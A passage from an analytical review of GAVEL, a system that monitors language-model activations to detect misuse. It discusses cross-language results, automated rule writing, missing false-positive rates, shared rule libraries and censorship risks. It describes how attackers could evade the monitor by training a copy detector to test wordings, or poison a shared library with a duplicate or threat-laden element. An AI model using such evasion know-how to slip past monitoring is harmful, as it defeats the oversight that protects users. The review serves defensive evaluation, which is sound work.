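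All four models are much smaller than those the leading laboratories offered in late 2026, and the GAVEL paper includes no test on a larger one. Probes have worked on large models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GAVEL's method of collecting training data is less certain to work on them. It requires the model to revise hateful or threatening sentences while thinking about hate speech or threats, and a model with strong safety training may refuse. The saved activations would then come from a model refusing the request. A laboratory could avoid this by collecting the data from a version without the safety training, but it would have to check that the detector still worked on the finished model.

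### Spanish and Mandarin

Monitoring activations could remove the need to rewrite every element for each language. To test this, the researchers trained the detector on English texts and ran it on Spanish and Mandarin conversations in four randomly chosen misuse categories. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Misuse category | English | Spanish | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 94% / 0% |
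| Phishing | 95% / 0% | 95% / 2% | 86% / 1% |
| Delusional thinking | 90% / 1% | 95% / 0% | 90% / 1% |
| Tax authority scam | 86% / 0% | 97% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| Average TPR | 93% | 96% | 92% |

Changing the language made almost no difference on average, which is a strong result for a detector trained only on English texts. By contrast, Llama Guard 4 caught far fewer violations outside English in Meta's own test. GAVEL's results for individual categories varied more. It missed 14% of phishing in Mandarin, compared with 5% in English, while its detection of tax scams rose by about 12 points in both Spanish and Mandarin. That rise is more likely to come from blunter threats in the Spanish and Mandarin conversations than from Mistral recognising threats better in those languages. If so, the conversations weren't equally difficult.

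Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that the community needs to write example texts in only one popular language, but they tested only four categories in two of the world's most widely used languages, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. If a model handles Amharic or Lao poorly, its activations would give the detector less information. Some elements also depend on local knowledge. For example, "Spread hate speech" has to cover insults that no English text contains, and a model may not represent an unfamiliar slur as hateful.

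The test also doesn't show that monitoring activations works better across languages than monitoring text. A capable judge model can read Spanish and Mandarin too, and the researchers didn't run GPT-4 on the same conversations for comparison.

### Writing rules automatically

Defining elements and collecting hundreds of texts for each is a lot of work for a small organisation, so the researchers also released a tool, besides GAVEL Studio, that uses language models to do most of it. The tool's interface displays the elements as the detector finds them.

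A user first describes a scenario to a chat agent. For a scam in which a chatbot poses as someone's boss and asks for gift cards, the agent would ask how the boss and the employee talk, whether the chatbot gives instructions or makes conversation, and which policy is at risk. Two processes then use the description in parallel. The first searches the existing elements, writes a rule, proposes any missing elements, and generates example texts for the new ones. A judge model checks the rule and then the texts. The second process lists variations of the misuse and generates conversations for testing the rule.

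The weakness is that the rule and its test come from the same description. If the user forgets to mention that real managers also buy gift cards for their staff, the rule may flag those managers, and the test may not include a conversation that reveals the mistake.

The researchers also tried the tool on outside data, giving it only descriptions of the datasets. In these tests, mentioned earlier, the TPRs were 76% to 98%, but the researchers published no FPRs. The results show that, without manual tuning, the tool can produce a detector that responds to the intended harm. But without an FPR, an operator can't tell how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose one conversation in a hundred breaks the policy on political risk, where the TPR was 97%. With an FPR of 1%, about half of the alarms would be real. With an FPR of 50%, about one in fifty would be. The published result is compatible with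 either FPR. ToxiGen, the source of the hateful statements in these tests, also contains harmless statements about the same minority groups, so the researchers could easily have measured the FPR there.

The phishing result is weak even without a false positive rate. The automatically written rule missed about one in four of the outside examples, while the hand-written rule missed one in twenty on the researchers' own conversations. The outside examples are labelled as guidance on phishing, which may be harder to recognise than a finished phishing message.

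### How far the comparison with Snort and YARA holds

A YARA rule for a string of bytes gives the same result on the same file everywhere. If a bank in Madrid gets a false alarm, it can send the file to the rule's author in Tel Aviv, who will see the same alarm and can fix the rule. A GAVEL rule can give different results in Madrid and Tel Aviv, because each organisation's detector has learned its own version of a concept such as "threaten". Results can differ even on a single model. In the researchers' own tests on Mistral, the same rule flagged 0% of harmless e-commerce conversations in one case and 14% in another.

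A GAVEL rule is therefore closer to a written definition than to a signature, and each recipient has to test how well their own detector applies it. This would be easier if every shared rule came with harmful and harmless test conversations and the scores that a correctly trained detector should reach. The automated tool already generates conversations that could be a starting point. No published test has one organisation load a rule written by another, which is the kind of sharing that the comparison with Snort and YARA is about.

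Text rules that go beyond exact matching, such as SYARA rules with similarity thresholds, have a milder form of this problem. If Black Hat's "Rules for Neural Traffic" really was about matching patterns in token streams, as Rousseau described it, the shareable rule sets she mentions would be much easier to reuse elsewhere than GAVEL's.

### Who would maintain a shared library

Snort and YARA rules mostly don't interfere with each other, so a library can contain two rules for the same malware without harm. GAVEL's elements do interfere, because the detector trains on all of them together and labels each text 1 for its own element and 0 for every other. Suppose one organisation contributes "threaten" and another contributes "intimidate", with 240 training texts each that are practically interchangeable. For a text of this kind, the label for "threaten" is 1 half the time and 0 the other half.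 The prediction that minimises the training penalty is then

$$p = \frac{240}{240 + 240} = 0.5$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the detector would no longer find any threats. With three duplicates, the probability would fall to a third. The operator could lower the threshold, but that could cause more false alarms.

A malicious contributor could exploit the same effect by submitting an innocent-sounding element whose example texts are full of threats. Somebody therefore has to merge duplicates and read the contributed texts. The maintainer would also have to track versions, since a change to the texts for "threaten" affects all three current rules that use it. The automated tool checks the existing elements before it proposes new ones, but this helps only if everyone starts from the same inventory.

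The slides from Pankajakshan and colleagues show a community contributing elements and rules, alongside a government standard and a company's own policy. A model owner copies or edits whichever rules it wants. The slides don't show which organisation would run the library. An industry group could host it, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which introduced security guidelines and open tools for AI agents at the same Black Hat conference (Kerravala, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*). Guidelines and tools need maintenance too, but a GAVEL library would also need people to decide what counts as a threat and to retest the elements on new models.

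### Whether publishing the rules helps attackers

Publishing everything would give an attacker a list of elements to avoid. It would also let an attacker with a copy of the same open model use the example texts to train a nearly identical detector. They could then test different wordings on that detector until one went undetected, without sending the defender any suspicious messages.

The attacker's copy of the detector would be less useful against a closed model, because the copy and the original would have learned from different activations. Wordings that evade the copy might still evade the original, but the researchers didn't test this. GAVEL also lets operators keep some of their elements and rules private. But other organisations can't use what is kept private, so operators that protect themselves this way would contribute less to the shared library.

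Openness also helps defenders, because outsiders can point out rules that are too broad. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers probably depends on the kind of misuse. A scammer who sends thousands of messages has good reason to study the rules, while a lonely user whose chatbot is encouraging a delusion isn't trying to evade anything.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

The elections rule covers any content about electoral politics, including neutral material, and people disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to write it. Rozenfeld and colleagues again reply that each operator can choose its own rules.

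This is a good answer for a shop that doesn't want its chatbot discussing politics, but it's less convincing for default rules and government standards. The researchers expect newcomers to adopt existing rule sets with minimal effort, so many operators would probably keep the rules that came with the library. The people in the monitored conversations have no say in either case.

Much of the disagreement would also be about the elements, where it is harder to notice. The definition of "conspiratorial" includes misinformation, and GPT-4.1 wrote the 300 texts used to train the detector for it. A rule that looks uncontroversial can therefore contain a language model's judgement about which claims are false. The texts are public, however, and short enough for a critic to read in an afternoon, which nobody could do with the million passages behind Reflection AI's probe.

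The existing elements also make censorship easy. Because "LGBTQ+" is a topic, an operator or a government could flag every conversation that mentions sexual orientation with this rule:

```
alert if topic:LGBTQ+
```

Text classifiers can do the same. GAVEL's readable format would at least make such a rule obvious to anyone allowed to see it, but GAVEL does not require operators to publish their rules.

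### Use since the release

When the researchers released GAVEL in January 2026, they described its vocabulary and rules as a starting point. They chose not to write rules for existing safety benchmarks, a task they thought a community could do better over time. Six months later, SC Media still called GAVEL a research project and described the open system of elements and rules as a goal. It isn't clear how many outside contributors, companies or regulators have taken it up since.

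Other researchers are trying to enforce company policies using a model's activations. *AASE* (2026) describes a framework of lightweight probes, with separate techniques for harmful content, for injected instructions meant to take over an AI agent, and for compliance with an organisation's own policies. Like GAVEL, the framework needs access to the model's activations.
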